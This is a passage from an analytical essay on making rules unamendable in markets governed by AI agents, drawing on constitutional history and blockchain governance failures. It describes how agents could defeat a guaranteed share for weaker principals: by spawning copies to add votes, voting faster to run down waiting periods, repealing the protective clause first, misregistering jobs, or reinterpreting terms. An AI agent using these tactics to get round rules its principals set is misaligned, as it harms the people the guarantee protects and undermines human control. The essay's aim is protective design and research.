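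South Africa's government did much the same with senators. The constitution protected the right of Cape Province voters classified as Coloured to vote on the same roll as whites. Changing this required a two-thirds vote of both houses of parliament sitting together, as did changing the clause that set this requirement. The National Party lacked a two-thirds majority, and the highest court struck down its attempt to change the roll without one. In 1955 the government enlarged the Senate and changed how senators were chosen, which required only ordinary majorities. The party then held 77 of the 89 seats, and the following year it had the votes to remove the Coloured voters from the roll.

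The South African lock protected the voting right and the lock itself, but not the makeup of the body that voted. The market would have to apply the same lock to any change in who can vote. If it gave votes to principals instead of instances, Ana's copies would add no votes.

### Ten rounds or ten days

Waiting periods have a similar weakness if they are counted in voting rounds. Suppose an amendment to the guarantee must wait ten rounds and then pass a second time. Ten rounds would take a decade in a parliament that takes up amendments once a year, but only ten minutes if the market votes once a minute, so the wait could end while Dana is asleep. At that rate, a week's notice would require 10,080 rounds. If the agents can decide how often they vote, they can shorten the wait without amending the rule that sets it.

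A delay helps only if something useful can happen before the second vote. Norwegians elect a new parliament between the two decisions, so the second vote may come from different people with a fresh mandate. Ten agents that vote again after ten minutes are the same voters with nearly the same information. Li and Hai also found that repeated votes by one model mostly repeat its mistakes.

The market should therefore count the delay in days, notify every principal when it starts, and have the principals cast the second vote themselves. Proposals should also expire. Otherwise Ana's agents could file hundreds now, wait out the delays, and bring up whichever one suits her at the time.

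### Repealing the lock first

Suppose the market adopts the clause "Nobody may change the 10 percent guarantee." Other amendments take seven votes, and Ana can count on eight because she has persuaded Ben to join her. The clause forbids cutting the guarantee but doesn't forbid repealing the clause itself. Ana's agent therefore proposes the repeal first and then the cut, and both pass.

Portugal's 1976 constitution listed principles that no amendment could change, including collective ownership of the means of production. In 1989 an amendment removed that principle from the list. Roznai (2017) points out in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* that nobody ever asked the court to review the change.

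Some lawyers accept this two-step method, and others would allow both steps in a single act because the result is the same. Roznai rejects both views and argues that courts should read every unamendable clause as protecting itself, even if it doesn't mention itself. He concedes that a clause people can remove in two steps still has some value, because the extra step forces a public debate and may make politicians hesitate. These benefits would be small in a market where the two votes can take place a minute apart.

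A vote-counting program also detects only the tricks that someone has programmed it to detect. The drafters should therefore write the protection out in full: "Nobody may change the guarantee or this clause." They would need to protect the voter roll and the power to replace the program that applies the clause in the same way.

Who adopts the clause also matters. In 1884, France amended its constitution to ban any amendment abolishing the republic, and Roznai argues that a ban added this way can't bind later amenders. In his theory, the people who make a constitution delegate the power to amend it. They can limit that power, but the amenders who hold it can't permanently limit themselves.

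The theory applies almost literally to the computing market. Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana could forbid their agents to change the guarantee, and the agents could not lift the ban by voting. AgentCity already works this way, since humans write its two upper layers of rules. The theory is less useful for agents that vote in their own right and wrote their own founding rules, because nobody delegated authority to them.

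### Timelocks and code that nobody can change

Organizations that run on blockchains can make their programs immutable, so that nobody can change the rules, or upgradeable. In a common upgradeable design, users send requests to a small fixed program, which forwards them to a second program containing the rules. Whoever controls upgrades can replace the second program by pointing the first at a new one. Many upgradeable systems add a timelock, which delays an approved change for a fixed time so that people can inspect it and withdraw their money if they dislike it.

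An "unamendable" rule in upgradeable code is only as hard to remove as the code is to upgrade. If seven votes can replace the market's program, they can also remove the guarantee, whatever restrictions the old program contained.

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project on Ethereum, let a two-thirds supermajority carry out a proposal one day after it was filed. In April 2022 an attacker filed a proposal that would hand over the project's funds and waited a day. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, deposited it to gain more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. The project lost about $182 million.

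Beanstalk's one-day delay came before the decisive votes existed, so members could not see who would win. Counting only the voting power that members held when the proposal was filed would have helped, because it would have excluded the borrowed money. Putting the delay after the vote would also have helped.

Immutable code can't be taken over through an upgrade, but it can still act on false data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a blockchain is designed to run programs correctly, and that those programs can verify which source their outside data came from but not whether the data are true. Suppose an immutable program guarantees Dana 10 percent of the morning hours but relies on a registry to know whose jobs are whose. If Ana can register her jobs under Dana's name, she can use Dana's hours without changing the program. Allen and colleagues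 also warn that combining AI agents with blockchains could produce autonomous agents or harmful contracts that nobody can stop.

### Reasons to lock a rule

The guarantee matters most to people who expect to lose votes. Chen and Dana have two agents between them, and if the guarantee were easy to amend, they would keep their hours only as long as the others let them. Making it hard or impossible to amend protects them without giving them a veto over everything else.

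Locks also make promises credible. Dana might pay for new machines if she can rely on her share of the hours for years, but not if a vote next week could take it away. Distrust of a promise caused a similar problem at Steem, a social network on a blockchain that Xia and colleagues list among networks with known takeover risks. The company behind Steem held a large share of its tokens and had said it would not vote with them. When the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company in 2020, the network's elected operators didn't trust the promise, so they froze the tokens. Large exchanges then helped Sun replace the operators by voting with their customers' deposits. Many users left for a copy of the network, called Hive, that excluded the company's tokens.

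A lock can also slow down drift and capture. An update to a shared base model might change the way many agents vote overnight, or an attacker might control them for an hour. A higher threshold protects poorly against this because it relies on some voters still objecting. If all ten agents run on the updated model, they might abolish the guarantee unanimously. A delay of several days or a requirement that the principals agree would work better, since neither depends on the agents' judgment.

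### Errors, founders and pressure to cheat

The delay that stops an attacker also slows repairs. In September 2021, an approved update to Compound, a lending platform, contained a bug that paid some users far too many tokens. Nobody could switch off the payments, and a fix had to go through about a week of voting and waiting. One answer is to let a trusted person pause a program but not rewrite it, though a pause at the wrong moment can also do harm.

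A rule can become wrong even if it contains no bug. In Niranjani and colleagues' public goods game, the evolved rule to contribute everything became harmful when the incentives changed. If the designers had made it unamendable, agents could have stopped wasting their tokens only by breaking it. Locking rules that keep later choices open, such as the right to propose changes, is safer than locking rules that depend on current conditions.

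Entrenchment also lets founders bind people who never agreed with them. In 1861 the US Congress proposed an amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery. Too few states ratified it, but the proposal shows that a majority may want to entrench even slavery. In an agent population, the founders could be gone within days while their rules continue to bind their successors indefinitely. Setting an expiry date for the entrenchment reduces this problem, because the members at that time must decide whether to renew it.

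Roznai replies that the people keep the power to make a new constitution, so an unamendable clause binds only those who amend the existing one. France's constitution of 1791 was supposed to stand unamended for about ten years, but the monarchy it established fell in 1792. In the market, the four owners could likewise shut down the program and start another. This protects the owners, but an agent with no control over the machines can't do the same.

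When a rule is hard to amend and blocks something powerful people want, they may reinterpret it instead. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) discusses laws that people regard as practically impossible to amend even though no clause says so, including the US Constitution and the Sherman Antitrust Act. Courts can keep such texts usable by reading them in new ways, but reinterpretation can also make a guarantee worthless. For example, if Ana's agents can decide that "morning" starts at 3 a.m., they can give Dana her full 10 percent in hours that nobody wants.

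### What happens to rigid constitutions

Unamendable clauses have become much more common. Roznai reports that 17 percent of constitutions enacted from 1789 to 1944 contained one, compared with 27 percent from 1945 to 1988 and 53 percent from 1989 to 2013. Courts in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil can strike down amendments that violate protected principles. Yet Versteeg and Zackin find that most democratic constitutions change often, and they dispute that constitutions exist mainly to entrench broad principles. A country can make a few clauses unamendable and still revise the rest freely.

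In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) studied how long 792 constitutions since 1789 lasted. They estimate that a constitution has a 70 percent chance of reaching age fifty if it is easy to amend and a 13 percent chance if it is hard to amend. To measure ease, they modeled how often countries amended their constitutions, then predicted each constitution's amendment rate from its amendment procedure alone. "Easy" and "hard" mean one standard deviation above and below the average on this measure.

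Their explanation is that a leader who can't change an inconvenient rule may throw out the whole constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have kept President Getúlio Vargas from being reelected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and replaced it. Later presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their term limits amended instead, and those constitutions survived.

In these later cases, however, the constitution survived because the limit was dropped. The 70 percent figure measures how long constitutions last, not how well they protect any particular rule. Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814 with 316 amendments, which helped turn a monarchy with limited voting rights into a parliamentary democracy. Those changes were good for Norway, but Dana would gain little from a market constitution that lasted for decades after dropping her guarantee. Countries with calmer politics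 may also be more willing to adopt flexible rules, and the researchers could only partly control for this.

The amendment rule's effect on the number of amendments is less clear. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) finds that a country's amendment rate under its previous constitution predicts amendments better than its current rule does. Still, data on 103 democracies link stricter rules to fewer amendments, and the link is clearest for fundamental changes. Some countries rarely amend their constitutions even though their rules make it easy. A new agent population has no amendment history, so its designers would have to guess how often the agents will want amendments.

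Presidential term limits give more direct evidence on evasion. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and none of them openly ignored the constitution. Two thirds of the attempts involved an amendment. Other presidents got courts to reinterpret the limit, delayed elections, or installed a successor they hoped to control. Some adopted a new constitution and restarted the count, and this method worked every time.

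Forty percent of the attempts to amend failed, usually because of popular resistance. Courts helped presidents stay in office more often than they stopped them, and only Colombia's court blocked an attempt. Opponents can see an attempt to amend and organize against it, so even a clause that a majority could eventually change may protect people by drawing attention to the attempt. For the market, this is another reason to alert Chen and Dana as soon as anyone proposes to change the guarantee, and to tell them in plain language what they would lose.

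### Locks in experiments with AI agents

The experiments on self-governing agents did not test any of this directly. Rehm's fishery had limits that no law could override, but every version kept them, so the results can't show what difference they made. In Emergence World, the same threshold applied to every article, so no article had special protection.

To test this directly, researchers could give several groups of agents the same guarantee for their weakest member. The guarantee would be an ordinary rule in some groups. In others, a clause would protect it from amendment, and in the rest, the clause would also protect itself and the voter roll. The agents could start copies of themselves, and the researchers would record whether any of them used copies to reach the threshold or repealed the clause first. In half of the runs, the guarantee should become harmful to everyone partway through,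 because a clause that holds against Ana's copies might also keep the group from fixing a bad rule.
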